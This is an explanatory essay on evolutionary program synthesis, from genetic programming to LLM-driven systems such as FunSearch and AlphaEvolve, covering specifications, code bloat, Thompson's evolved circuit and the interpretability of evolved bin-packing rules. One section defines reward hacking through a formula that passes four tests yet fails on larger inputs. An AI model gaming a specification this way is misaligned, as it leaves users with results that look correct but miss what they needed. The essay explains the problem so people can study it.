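# Understanding evolved programs and specifying what they do

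## What is evolutionary program synthesis, and what would it mean to understand its results?

Evolutionary program synthesis produces computer programs through variation and selection instead of having a person write them. A computer runs each program in a collection of candidates, scores the results, builds new candidates from those that scored well, and repeats the process many times. The user supplies the material to build programs from and the scoring rule, and does not need to know in advance what a good program would look like. People have used the method to fit formulas to measurements, control industrial processes, pack items into bins and schedule jobs in Google's data centres.

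Alan Turing suggested something like evolutionary program synthesis in 1950, and Nichael Cramer evolved small tree-shaped programs in the mid-1980s. John Koza's 1992 book *Genetic Programming* turned the idea into a field and popularised its name. In genetic programming, the classical form, random edits change the programs. Since 2023, a large language model (LLM) has made the edits in the best-known systems, a newer form called LLM-driven evolution here. In both forms, the finished program has no designer in the ordinary sense. Anyone can read the code, but nobody planned it, so there is nobody to ask why a given line is there. The search kept the program because of its score, which may or may not be a good measure of what its users needed.

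### The loop

A run first needs a representation, which is a way of storing programs so that the computer can cut them up and alter them. Koza used expression trees. In the tree for n × (n − 1), the multiplication is at the top, with n on one branch and a subtraction on the other, and the subtraction has n and 1 beneath it. The user chooses which operations the trees may contain and which variables and constants may appear at the ends of the branches. *A Genetic Programming Tutorial* lists both choices among the preparatory steps of a run, along with the fitness measure and the settings that control the search.

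The computer then assembles a starting population at random from those parts, usually with a limit on the depth of the trees. Most of these programs perform poorly, but some do better than others, which is enough to start with. Code called the evaluator runs each candidate program and computes its fitness using the fitness function, a rule that turns measured behaviour into a score.

Selection then determines which programs become parents. A common method, the tournament, draws a few candidates at random and keeps the best of them as a parent. Better programs therefore become parents more often, but the best one may not be chosen and a poor one sometimes is. Variation then creates children from the parents. Crossover swaps a randomly chosen piece of one parent for a randomly chosen piece of another, while mutation replaces a piece of a single parent with new random material. The children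 form the next generation, and the process repeats until a program scores well enough or the computing budget runs out.

*Example of a Run of Genetic Programming*, a 2003 page from Koza's company, gives population sizes in the thousands or millions for real runs. These runs typically apply crossover to about 90% of the individuals, plain copying to about 8% and mutation to about 1%.

### One generation by hand

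Suppose someone wants a formula for the number of matches in a football league where every team plays every other team twice, once at home and once away. They have counted the matches for leagues of one, two, three and four teams and got 0, 2, 6 and 12. A program's fitness is the sum of the absolute differences between its answers and these four counts, so lower is better. The starting population holds three random trees: n × n, n − 1 and the constant 3, where n is the number of teams.

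| Program | Answers for 1, 2, 3, 4 teams | Errors | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Starting population* | | | |
| n × n | 1, 4, 9, 16 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10 |
| n − 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 4, 9 | 14 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 1, 3, 9 | 16 |
| *Next generation* | | | |
| n × (n − 1) | 0, 2, 6, 12 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| n | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 0, 3, 8 | 12 |
| n × (n − 2) | −1, 0, 3, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10 |

Selection runs as tournaments of two, in which the program with the lower error wins. Suppose n × n beats 3 in the first tournament and n − 1 beats 3 in the second. The two winners become the parents for crossover. The computer picks a random point in each parent's tree and swaps the pieces that start there. If it picks the right-hand n in n × n and the top of the tree in n − 1, which is the whole expression, then n × n becomes n × (n − 1) and n − 1 becomes n.

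In a third tournament, n × n wins again, beating n − 1, and becomes the parent for mutation. The computer replaces the right-hand n with a randomly generated expression, n − 2, which gives the child n × (n − 2). The constant 3 never won a tournament, so it drops out.

One of the three children is exactly right, a stroke of luck that is rare in real runs. The mutated child has a total error of 10, the same as its parent's, but the parent overshoots every answer by n and the child undershoots every answer by n. A search that uses only the total error cannot distinguish them.

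### Other ways to store a program

Linear genetic programming stores a program as a list of instructions rather than a tree. The instructions act on numbered memory cells, so the league formula might be written as "R1 = R0 − 1", then "R0 = R0 × R1". Mutation changes an instruction, and crossover swaps stretches of instructions between two lists. This format looks more like machine code and, unlike a plain tree, lets later instructions reuse a stored result.

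Push, a language that Lee Spector designed for evolution, keeps each type of data on its own stack, where the last item added is the first removed. An instruction takes its inputs from the relevant stacks and does nothing if they hold too few items. Almost any sequence of instructions can therefore run, even after random edits. Other systems use a grammar, a set of rules for building legal expressions in a programming language. Evolution then modifies a string of integers, and each integer determines which rule to apply next. The designer can influence the resulting programs by changing the rules.

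Digital organisms are less central examples of evolutionary program synthesis. In Thomas Ray's Tierra, from the early 1990s, the programs are short pieces of machine code that mainly copy themselves inside a shared memory. Copying errors create variation. Programs that copy themselves faster or survive longer leave more copies, so selection happens without an evaluator ranking them against a target. Avida, a related system, works similarly, but experimenters often reward particular computations.

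### When a language model writes the changes

Swapping random subtrees edits code blindly, and somebody must first carefully choose operations and edits that suit the problem. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced FunSearch, which replaces the random edits with edits by an LLM that has learned common patterns from large amounts of human code. They describe the LLM as a mutation and crossover operator, so the rest of the loop stays recognisable.

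One of FunSearch's test problems was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest collection of points with no three in a line, in an n-dimensional grid with three positions along each axis. The user gives FunSearch an `evaluate` function that scores a solution, and usually a skeleton, a program that stays fixed apart from one function. For cap sets, the skeleton starts with an empty collection and repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that doesn't put three in a line. Evolution changes only the function that assigns priorities, which at first returns a constant.

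At each step, FunSearch draws two earlier versions of that function and puts them into a prompt in order of score, labelled `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`. Below them it adds an empty function, `priority_v2`, for the LLM to fill in. The evaluator runs the new function, discards it if it exceeds the time or memory limit or returns an invalid output, and otherwise stores it with its score.

The stored programs live on separate "islands" that evolve independently, so that one mediocre idea cannot spread to all of them. Every four hours, FunSearch clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each from a top program on a surviving island. When it chooses programs for a prompt, it favours high scores and, among programs with identical scores on every input, shorter code, which mildly encourages concise programs. Classical genetic programming, by contrast, often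 produces bloat, where programs grow without a matching gain in fitness.

FunSearch needed on the order of a million LLM samples to produce the results in the paper. In eight dimensions it found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before, but only four of 140 runs reached that size.

Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines and used millions of samples, whereas AlphaEvolve evolves entire files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. Unlike FunSearch, AlphaEvolve benefits from larger models. Its original version combined a fast Gemini model that produced many candidates with a stronger one that produced fewer but better ones.

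The user marks the blocks of code that may change and supplies a function that returns one or more scores. The prompt contains earlier programs with their scores and any background the user adds, which can include whole papers. The LLM usually responds with edits, each giving a passage to find and its replacement. In one example from Novikov and colleagues, the LLM explains its edits to an image classifier in a short paragraph, saying that it will add capacity and then add regularisation to help the classifier handle new images. Random crossover provides no such explanation, but the LLM's explanation only gives reasons to expect the change to help, since it was written before anyone had run the edited program.

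Sometimes the evolved program is only a means of finding what the user wants. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems, mostly in what they call search mode, where each evolved program is a search procedure. It has a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best mathematical object found so far, and is scored on the quality of the object it returns. A series of these procedures may contribute to the final result, some by making large early gains and others by making fine adjustments. Georgiev and colleagues say that these programs are not easy to interpret, though mathematicians can still study the final object. In their generalizer mode, the program has to construct a solution for any size of the problem and is scored on many sizes. This is harder, but the program may then contain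 a pattern that a mathematician can recognize.

AlphaEvolve has since become a commercial product. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a private preview in December 2025, and *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced the general release on 9 July 2026. Customers supply a seed program and an evaluator, and run the evaluator themselves. The runs described in the release announcement are small by FunSearch's standards. The retailer Coolblue reports 200 iterations, a group at Old Dominion University about 500 evaluations, and the payments company Klarna nearly 6,000 candidate programs over three weeks. These counts do not all measure the same thing, but all are far below a million. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), algorithms that the system optimised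 now run in critical parts of Google's infrastructure.

### Intended outcome, specification and behaviour

In the football league example, the person who started the run wanted a formula that gives the right number of matches for a league of any size. That is the intended outcome, whether or not they ever write it down.

The search had no access to it, only to four counted leagues, a rule for adding up errors, and a short list of permitted operations. These make up the specification, which is everything given to the search to define what is wanted. In general, a specification includes tests, the fitness function, constraints and any formal conditions. In LLM-driven evolution, it also includes the wording of the prompt. *Example of a Run of Genetic Programming* says the purpose of the fitness measure is "to specify what the human wants".

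Then there is what the program does when it runs, on the tested inputs and on all the others. Consider this candidate:

n × (n − 1) + (n − 1) × (n − 2) × (n − 3) × (n − 4)

For leagues of one to four teams, one of the factors in the long product is zero, so the product is zero and the program returns 0, 2, 6 and 12. The total error is zero, so by the specification this program is as good as n × (n − 1). But for five teams it returns 44 matches instead of 20, and for twenty teams it returns 93,404 instead of 380.

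So a program can meet its specification perfectly and still miss the intended outcome. This one does so without any deception, because infinitely many formulas pass through the four points and the search had no other information to choose between them. When a program scores highly through such a gap between the specification and the intended outcome, without achieving that outcome, it is usually called reward hacking.

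Often the designer should have written a better specification, and here one more counted league would have exposed the bad formula. The work this takes seems to vary a great deal. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours, on average, to set up a problem for AlphaEvolve. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months getting what they had written to match what they meant, as they kept discovering constraints they had not known they needed to state. The choice of problems probably explains much of the difference. Georgiev and colleagues took theirs from the literature, and most could be restated as maximizing or minimizing a number, so much of the specifying was already done.

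### Readable and interpretable

"Understanding" an evolved program can mean at least two things. Readability is how easily a person can follow the code step by step. Interpretability is how well a person can predict the program's behaviour and explain why it works. *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026) describes the code that AlphaEvolve returns as human-readable. This is a claim about readability, and it could be true even if nobody can explain why the program works.

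Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, draw this distinction for programs that FunSearch and a similar system evolved. They borrow a test of interpretability from Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, which says that a method passes if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". Herrmann and Pallez then make the test more demanding by asking whether someone looking at the evolved code could have predicted that it would beat the standard method.

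*Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) raises a decent objection to the test, which is that it leaves open whether the user may use tools. If tools are allowed, the user can run an identical copy of the system and predict every result perfectly, so everything counts as interpretable. If tools are forbidden, most of modern science fails the test, because it depends on instruments.

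The first half of this objection is a serious problem for evolved programs, because anyone with the file can run a copy, and doing so teaches them nothing about why the program works. The sensible fix is to let the person use pencil, paper and past experiments, but not run the program on the case they are predicting. The prediction then has to come from their own account of the program. This is also why the definition of interpretability used here has a second half, which requires the person to say why the program works.

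The formula n × (n − 1) does well on both halves. Each of the n teams hosts each of the other n − 1 teams once, so the formula must hold for a league of any size, and someone who sees this can answer 380 for twenty teams without having tested a league that large. The longer formula is nearly as readable, since it uses only subtraction, multiplication and one addition. But a reader who finds that it is correct for the four known leagues and assumes the extra product is harmless will also predict that it gives 380 for twenty teams, which is too low by 93,024.

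## Why is the code of evolved programs hard to follow?

Writers disagree about how well people can understand evolved programs. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose mortgage software rejects black applicants and accepts equally qualified white ones, even though the programmers withheld every applicant's race. If the software is a complicated neural network or a product of directed evolution, they write, it "may prove nearly impossible to understand why, or even how" this happens. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence by Genetic Programming*, a 2022 survey by Mei, Chen and colleagues, reports that models evolved by genetic programming consist of symbols, which tends to make them more interpretable than neural networks.

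The two claims involve different comparisons. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare evolved programs with decision trees, which are sequences of simple questions, and Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how some factors make others more or less likely. An auditor who inspected one of these might discover that it relied on applicants' addresses. Mei and colleagues compare evolved programs with neural networks, which store what they have learned in thousands or billions of numbers that mean little individually. Both claims could be true if evolved programs are harder to understand than decision trees but easier than neural networks.

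Bostrom and Yudkowsky group evolved algorithms with neural networks, but Mei (2021), in *Towards Better Explainable AI Through Genetic Programming*, lists genetic programs alongside decision trees as self-explanatory models. Program size probably accounts for much of this disagreement. In vehicle-routing experiments that Mei describes, ordinary genetic programming produced rules averaging 57 to 75 nodes, counting every operation, variable and constant. A patient reader can work through a rule of that size, but other runs have produced programs with more than a hundred million nodes.

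### Code with no effect

Consider this candidate for the football league problem:

n + (n − n) × (3 × n − n × (n − 2))

The program has 15 nodes when drawn as a tree. But n − n is always zero, so the product is always zero and the program returns n. The other 14 nodes are ineffective code, which means that deleting them wouldn't change the output. Researchers also call such code introns, after the stretches of a gene that cells cut out before making a protein. The final bracket looks like the main part of the calculation, so a reader may well spend the most effort on it, even though it has no effect on the output.

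Genetic programming produces a lot of code that has no effect. Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, recall that this baffled many early researchers, who found that such code made up the overwhelming majority if a run went on long enough.

How easily a reader can spot code that has no effect depends on how the system stores programs. In linear genetic programming, an instruction is ineffective if it writes to a memory cell that never influences the output, and a simple routine can find such instructions. In a tree, every piece feeds into the piece above it, so the reader has to notice that a calculation always cancels out.

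In *Have Your Spaghetti and Eat it Too*, Wolfson, Zakov and colleagues evolved programs to search a list for a given number. One program checks whether the current position holds the number, and moves to the next position if it doesn't. If it does, the program has nothing left to do, but it still sets a spare variable to the average of two others, which doesn't affect the answer. A person would have used the language's do-nothing instruction here, but both versions get the same score.

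Code can also have no effect on the tested cases but change the output for others. During selection, the extra product in the longer league formula was indistinguishable from ineffective code, but deleting it changes the answer for five teams. Someone who deleted it after checking only the tested cases would get a different program, although in this instance a better one.

### Why programs grow

Programs also tend to accumulate ineffective code during a run, which is a large part of bloat. *Simplification of genetic programs* (2022), a literature survey, describes models with bloat as difficult to understand and explain, and less robust. Researchers have proposed several causes of bloat, which have different implications for systems where an LLM edits the programs.

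One proposal is that spare code protects programs from crossover, which harms a program more often than it improves it. In the 15-node program above, nine nodes are in the final bracket. If crossover picks a node at random, it has a 60% chance of landing there. The program will then multiply the result of the new code by zero, so the child behaves exactly like its parent. A program that consists only of n has no spare code, so almost any change to it alters the output. Programs with spare code should therefore have more children that work as well as they do. But spare code also cancels the effect of changes that would have been improvements, so Banzhaf and Bakurov regard bloat as a serious problem for continued progress.

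William Langdon and Riccardo Poli offered an explanation in 1998 that doesn't depend on protection. Far more long programs than short ones produce any given behaviour. Only one single-node program returns n, but any expression could replace the final bracket in the example, so infinitely many longer programs return n too. When a search stops finding improvements, selection mostly chooses among programs with equal scores, and most of those that variation can reach are long.

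Crossover bias, which Stephen Dignum and Poli described in 2007, concerns the sizes of the children that crossover produces. Suppose two parents with 11 nodes each swap pieces, and one gives up nine nodes for a single variable. The children have 3 and 19 nodes. Their average is still 11, but a program with three nodes can rarely do anything useful, so the larger child is more likely to become a parent. Repeated crossover creates many very small programs, and selection keeps rejecting them.

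An equation by Poli and Nicholas McPhee shows what these explanations have in common. When crossover swaps pieces between two parents and chooses the swap points in the same way in both, one child gains whatever the other loses. Crossover alone therefore doesn't change the expected average size. That depends only on which sizes selection picks:

expected mean size in the next generation = sum over all sizes of (size × probability of selecting a program of that size)

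Suppose half the programs in a population have 5 nodes and half have 15, so the mean is 10. If selection picks the small ones 40% of the time and the large ones 60% of the time, the expected mean becomes 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 15 = 11. If it picks them equally often, the mean stays at 10. So under this kind of crossover, programs grow on average only if selection favours larger ones, and each explanation is a proposed reason why it does. The equation doesn't cover mutation, which can enlarge programs even when selection doesn't favour larger ones, if the new pieces tend to be bigger than the ones they replace.

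Walter Tackett's experiments in the early 1990s fit the equation well. As Banzhaf and Bakurov summarise them, programs grew in proportion to the strength of selection, and did not bloat at all when selection ignored fitness. But all three explanations predict this, so the results can't be used to choose between them.

Langdon's later paper, *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017), gives some support to the protection account. Langdon looked at children that had low fitness after crossover. In 90% of cases, the parent that supplied the top of the child's tree was smaller than average. Small programs were thus more fragile in these runs, as the protection account predicts. The other two mechanisms could also have been at work, since all three are compatible.

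### Changes that never reach the output

The same runs also show that little of a bloated program may matter. Langdon used a standard logic problem with six inputs, two of which determine which of the other four the program should output. He let evolution continue for up to 100,000 generations, and some programs grew to more than a hundred million nodes.

Most of that code was too deep in the tree to matter. An OR operation outputs true if at least one of its inputs is true, so changing one input makes no difference when the other is true. If the other input is true half the time, independently at each level, a change ten such levels below the top reaches the output in about one case in 1,000. In a large tree, some OR operations can block every change because their inputs are never both false. They always output true, so a constant could replace everything beneath them. Langdon shows two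 evolved trees that each contain three constants of this sort.

In 2022 he reported a more direct test, on deep evolved programs that do integer arithmetic. He inserted a random value partway through the calculation almost ten million times, and 99.7% of the test outputs stayed the same. Disruptions had much effect only near the top of the tree, and the effect fell exponentially with depth.

Readers may therefore be able to explain a huge program by studying its top few levels. But they need algebra or experiments to find the depth at which code stops having an influence, because the deep code looks much like the rest. The deep code is also unlikely to make sense, since changes there rarely affect the score and selection has had little chance to shape it.

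### No reward for modules or names

Even without its ineffective code, an evolved program would be unlike one that a person would write. Programmers usually divide a program into functions with separate jobs and helpful names, because they cannot keep the whole program in mind at once and because someone will have to change it later. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a similar strategy in circuit design, where engineers break a system into parts, restrict how the parts can affect one another, and repeat this at higher levels.

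A fitness function that measures only behaviour gives a neatly divided program and a tangled one the same score if they produce the same outputs. Modules might still help indirectly, because a change to one self-contained part is less likely to break the others, so the descendants of a modular program could improve faster. This argument is reasonable, but the benefit would take many generations to appear, and Langdon's very long runs did not seem to produce reusable building blocks. The argument may hold better for problems that divide more naturally into parts.

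A second program from Wolfson and colleagues shows that even short code can be confusing. Their harder task was to search a sorted list quickly, and 35 of 50 runs produced programs that made no errors on lists of up to 5,000 entries. These programs had 42 to 244 nodes. The researchers simplified one by hand from 50 nodes to 14 and recognised it as binary search, a textbook method that checks the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the number being sought, and repeats.

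Even in a program of 14 nodes, one instruction looks like a mistake. Two variables, which the researchers had labelled M0 and M1 before the run, mark the ends of the stretch left to search. When the number is larger than the middle entry, the program correctly moves M0 up to the middle, but then sets its answer to M1, the far end of the stretch. The next pass overwrites that answer, so the instruction matters only on the last pass, where it handles the case in which two entries remain and the number is the second. A person would probably have handled this case separately, perhaps with a comment.

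### Thompson's circuit

The most famous evolved design that people struggled to understand is an electronic circuit. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved it on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells a computer can rewire by changing the contents of a memory. He used 100 cells in one corner of the chip. A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell computed and how it connected to its neighbours.

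The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, ideally by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson provided neither a clock nor any components outside the chip. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, so the circuit had to time signals roughly 100,000 times slower than its parts.

For each of the 50 circuits in the population, the computer configured the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and based the score on the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. After about 3,500 generations the best circuit worked except for occasional spikes, which disappeared by around generation 4,100. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

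Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He eliminated about half of them by tracing the connections back from the output. A search program then fixed cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each one fixed if the circuit still performed as well. With some manual checks, this left 32 cells.

Several of the 32 cells had no connected path to the output, but holding their values constant made the circuit perform worse. One cell's computed value wasn't sent anywhere, yet holding it constant still disrupted the circuit severely. Thompson suggested that these cells might affect their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

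The circuit was also sensitive to its surroundings. It worked perfectly across the 10°C temperature range in which it had evolved, but made errors when Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the circuit to another region of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7%.

By 1999, Thompson and Paul Layzell had investigated the circuit and could explain most of it. Earlier popular accounts presented it as a mystery, which was roughly fair at the time. Science Frontiers (1998) reported that Thompson admitted he had no idea how it worked, and a magazine article, *Creatures from primordial silicone*, described it as a machine that nobody understood.

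They divided the circuit into three parts. While the input is high, the feedback loops in the first two parts switch off within about 20 nanoseconds, and the whole circuit stops changing. When the input drops, the first part begins to oscillate in a way that depends on how long the input was high. The other two parts use differences in this oscillation to set the output within 200 nanoseconds, and the third part then holds it steady.

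Thompson and Layzell also explained the cells with no visible connection. These cells all lie on or right beside the paths that carry signals from the first part to the other two, and the delays along those paths are crucial. When they varied the delays in a simulation, they saw effects similar to interfering with the cells.

The researchers could not explain how the first part's starting state comes to depend on the length of the pulse. A 1 kHz tone stays high for 500 microseconds at a time and a 10 kHz tone for 50, and they found no activity in the circuit during those periods. They measured its power consumption, monitored internal signals, and built a detector for very short pulses. They also ruled out self-heating as an explanation.

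Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips could tell the tones apart, so the circuit's memory seems to rely on some physical property of the original chip. The researchers guessed that an unknown stray capacitance charges or discharges slowly during the pulse, but they weren't sure.

The circuit is therefore partly understood. Thompson and Layzell explained how it turns a small physical difference into a clean output and why the strange cells matter, but not which physical effect creates the difference. They could also conclude that the circuit is very unlikely to start misbehaving suddenly after working for months, because its logic returns to the same stable state every time the input goes high.

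Only part of what makes Thompson's famous circuit hard to follow applies to software. A program in an ordinary programming language cannot normally use stray capacitance, because the language and the hardware are designed to hide such effects. The most mysterious part of the circuit therefore has no direct counterpart in an evolved formula or sorting routine. Evolved programs do share the circuit's lack of modules, and for the same reason, since Thompson notes that nothing in the circuit's encoding favoured modularity.

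### When a language model writes the code

LLM-driven evolution weakens several of these causes. An LLM has learned from code that people wrote for other people to read, so its edits often include separate functions, sensible names and comments. Any tidiness comes from the LLM's training and the prompt. The score still doesn't reward it, so selection won't necessarily preserve it.

There is also less reason to expect bloat. Crossover bias comes from swapping random subtrees, which these systems don't do. Protection should matter less if an LLM's edits break programs less often than random edits do. Long programs still outnumber short ones for any given behaviour, but an LLM doesn't sample them at random.

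*Mutation Without Variation* (2026) compares an LLM's edits with classical mutation in a small programming language. It limits the classical programs to a depth of four to keep them about as small as the LLM's, which suggests that the LLM's programs stayed small without a similar limit. But the experiment follows neutral chains of edits, with no selection for higher scores, so it is only weak evidence about whether selection would make the LLM's programs grow.

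AlphaEvolve evolves entire files, so the programs can be long. Even if every line has a purpose, a reader has to see how all the lines fit together to follow the program.

Some lines in an evolved program may have no purpose. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read an LLM's internal activations. The probes had to detect prompts to Google's Gemini that asked for help with cyberattacks. One large run generated and evaluated about 2,500 designs.

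The scores were noisy because the same design can perform better or worse depending on the random numbers that start its training. Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early improvement came from luck, and they reduced the noise by training each design several times. Noisy scores can lead selection to keep an edit that contributes nothing, and a reader who assumes that every surviving line helped will look for a reason that doesn't exist.

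Late in the process, the best programs began to include comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators". Kramár and colleagues think one of their own prompts was probably responsible, since it asked for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of. The LLM could also have imitated odd comments in the earlier programs included in its prompts. Comments are ineffective code in the strictest sense, because deleting them cannot change the output. A misleading comment therefore does not lower a program's score.

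The designs were less exotic than the comments about holograms suggest. Kramár and colleagues describe the best one, from the end of the run, in about a dozen lines of pseudocode. It computes a set of features at each position in the text and scales them with learned gates. It then takes the largest and smallest value of each feature across the whole text and combines these into a score. The training procedure adds two penalties, one on large weights and one on features that overlap. A strong design from early in the run was simpler still, and amounted to a type of probe that the researchers had also developed themselves, plus a learned weighting of its parts. A specialist could follow either design, but would learn more from the operations than from the comments.

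## Does readable code show why an evolved program works?

The best-documented dispute over this question concerns a few short rules for packing items into bins. Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved two of them with FunSearch and wrote that its programs "tend to be interpretable". In a reanalysis published in October 2025 and revised in June 2026, Herrmann and Pallez agreed that people can read the rules but found that reading alone explained only the simplest one.

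### Packing items as they arrive

Bin packing is the problem of fitting items of various sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In the online version, items arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before anyone knows the size of the next.

Three simple rules are standard. FirstFit puts the item in the first open bin with enough room. Among the open bins with enough room, BestFit picks the one with the least room and WorstFit picks the one with the most. All three open a new bin only when no open bin has enough room. If bins hold 150 units and the open ones have 70, 55 and 110 units free, in that order, an item of size 40 goes into the first bin under FirstFit, the second under BestFit and the third under WorstFit.

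A programmer can write any of these rules as a priority function, which scores each bin using the item's size and the free space in each bin. The item goes into the bin with the highest score, and an empty bin is always a candidate. FunSearch evolved only this function, starting from BestFit.

The evolved functions used fewer bins than BestFit. On lists of 1,000 items with sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100, BestFit used 4.94% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while the evolved function used 2.47% more. On lists of 5,000 items with a different spread of sizes, the figures were 3.98% and 0.68%. Herrmann and Pallez call the best functions for the two kinds of list c12 and c14.

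### c12, which a reader can work out

c12 is a series of conditions on the leftover space, meaning the room that would remain in a bin after the item went in.

| Leftover space | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

Suppose an item of size 40 arrives when the only open bin has 55 units free. Putting it in the open bin would leave 15 units, which scores 0.97. Putting it in an empty bin would leave 110, which scores 0.99, so c12 opens a new bin. FirstFit, BestFit and WorstFit would all have used the open bin.

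No item is larger than 100, so an empty bin always has at least 50 units left over and scores 0.99, which is higher than the score of any bin that would be left with 8 to 21 units. The rise from 0.9 to 0.98 within that range therefore has no effect on where items go, although it looks like careful grading. Herrmann and Pallez point out that ten lines of the function could be deleted for this reason.

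What remains is close to a combination of two standard rules. If the item would leave a bin with 7 units or fewer, c12 roughly follows BestFit. Otherwise it follows FirstFit among the bins that would have at least 22 units left, because these bins all have the same score and ties go to the earliest one. Herrmann and Pallez tested a tidied version that follows these rules exactly. It used the same number of bins as c12 on 68.8% of the test lists, and the difference was always less than two bins.

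The strategy works because no item is smaller than 20. If the item of size 40 went into the old bin, the last 15 units would stay empty. With 55 units still free, the bin can take an item of size 48 to 55, which would fill it almost completely. Eight of the 81 possible sizes are in that range, so each new item has about a 10% chance of fitting this well. If 30 items are still to come, the chance that at least one is in that range is about 96%, ignoring any smaller item that takes the space first.

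When only a few items remain, waiting is unlikely to help, and the new bin is often wasted. Herrmann and Pallez found that c12 did worse than BestFit on average when lists had fewer than 90 items. On lists of 500 items, it used 2.0% fewer bins than BestFit.

The FunSearch team (Romera-Paredes and colleagues) had already noticed most of this. They reported that several of their evolved rules use the tightest bin only if the fit is very tight, and they explained in their supplement that BestFit can leave gaps of 18 or 19 units, which no item can fill. c12 supports their claim fairly well, because a reader who knows the item sizes can explain it from the code.

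But the reader has to know the item sizes. The smallest item is 20, which isn't written anywhere in c12, and c12's strategy would make little sense if many items had a size of 10. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) tested evolved packing rules on many other kinds of list and found that the rules often did poorly.

### c14, whose threshold is not in the code

c14 evolved for bins of 100 units and items whose sizes follow a Weibull distribution, which here is a hump with an average of about 40. Its code is much shorter than c12's. For an item of size s and a bin with x units free, it first computes

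(x − 100)² / s + x² / s² + x² / s³

It then reverses the sign of this number for every bin that the item would not fill exactly. Finally, it subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score.

Without the final step, the rule would be easy to describe. It would fill a bin exactly if it could and otherwise almost always open a new one, because the formula usually gives its smallest value for the emptiest bin. The final step makes each score depend on a neighbouring bin. Here are the scores for an item of size 40 and the same three bins in two different orders:

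| Free space, in list order | Scores, in the same order | Where the item goes |
|---|---|---|
| 55, 70, 100 | −52.6, 26.9, 19.2 | The bin with 70 free |
| 70, 55, 100 | −25.6, −26.9, 46.2 | The empty bin |

It is hard to see why the order of the bins should matter for packing. Herrmann and Pallez write that they could not interpret c14 beyond this step from its code alone, so they turned to experiments.

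They first plotted the formula and found that a bin tends to score highly if it is nearly empty, or if the bin before it is nearly full. This seemed similar to WorstFit, so they ran 50,000 items through c14 and recorded what WorstFit would have done with each one. When both rules used an open bin, they usually chose the same one. But c14 often opened a new bin when WorstFit would have used an open one.

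Herrmann and Pallez then checked how much space WorstFit would have left in those old bins, and found a threshold of about 20 units. In practice, c14 fills a bin exactly if it can. Otherwise it puts the item where WorstFit would if that leaves more than about 20 units, and opens a new bin if not. Nobody could have found this threshold by looking for a 20 in c14's code, because the only numbers there are ones, twos and a three.

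The threshold makes sense for the same reason as c12's. Herrmann and Pallez (2025) said in a July talk, *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics*, that 8.4% of Weibull items are smaller than 20, so a gap smaller than that would probably stay empty for a long time.

Their description of c14 is only approximate, as they acknowledge. With the second order of bins in the table, WorstFit would leave 30 units in the bin with 70 free, so under their description c14 should use that bin, but it opens a new one.

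Herrmann and Pallez conclude that they had to study c14 as they would a black box, a program whose code they could not see. This seems slightly too strong, because c14's formula gave them the idea of comparing it with WorstFit, which someone without the code would have had to guess. But they needed several sets of experiments after that, and they report only the successful ones, so having the code doesn't seem to have saved them much work.

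### The EoH rule, which came with a description

Asking for an explanation during the search might help if the trouble with c14 is that nobody explained it. *Evolution of Heuristics* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) introduced EoH, a method in which each candidate consists of a few sentences describing an idea and the code that carries it out. The LLM writes the description first. Liu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and evolved their packing rule on five Weibull lists like those used for c14.

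The resulting code has comments on most lines and variables with names such as `hybrid_exp` and `adjust`. If r is the leftover space, x − s, the score simplifies to

x / ((eʳ + 0.7) × eʳ) + s × √r / x + (0.5 if x is more than 4s)

plus a constant that is the same for every bin. Herrmann and Pallez found this less opaque than c14, because each score depends only on the item and the bin itself, but still largely hard to explain.

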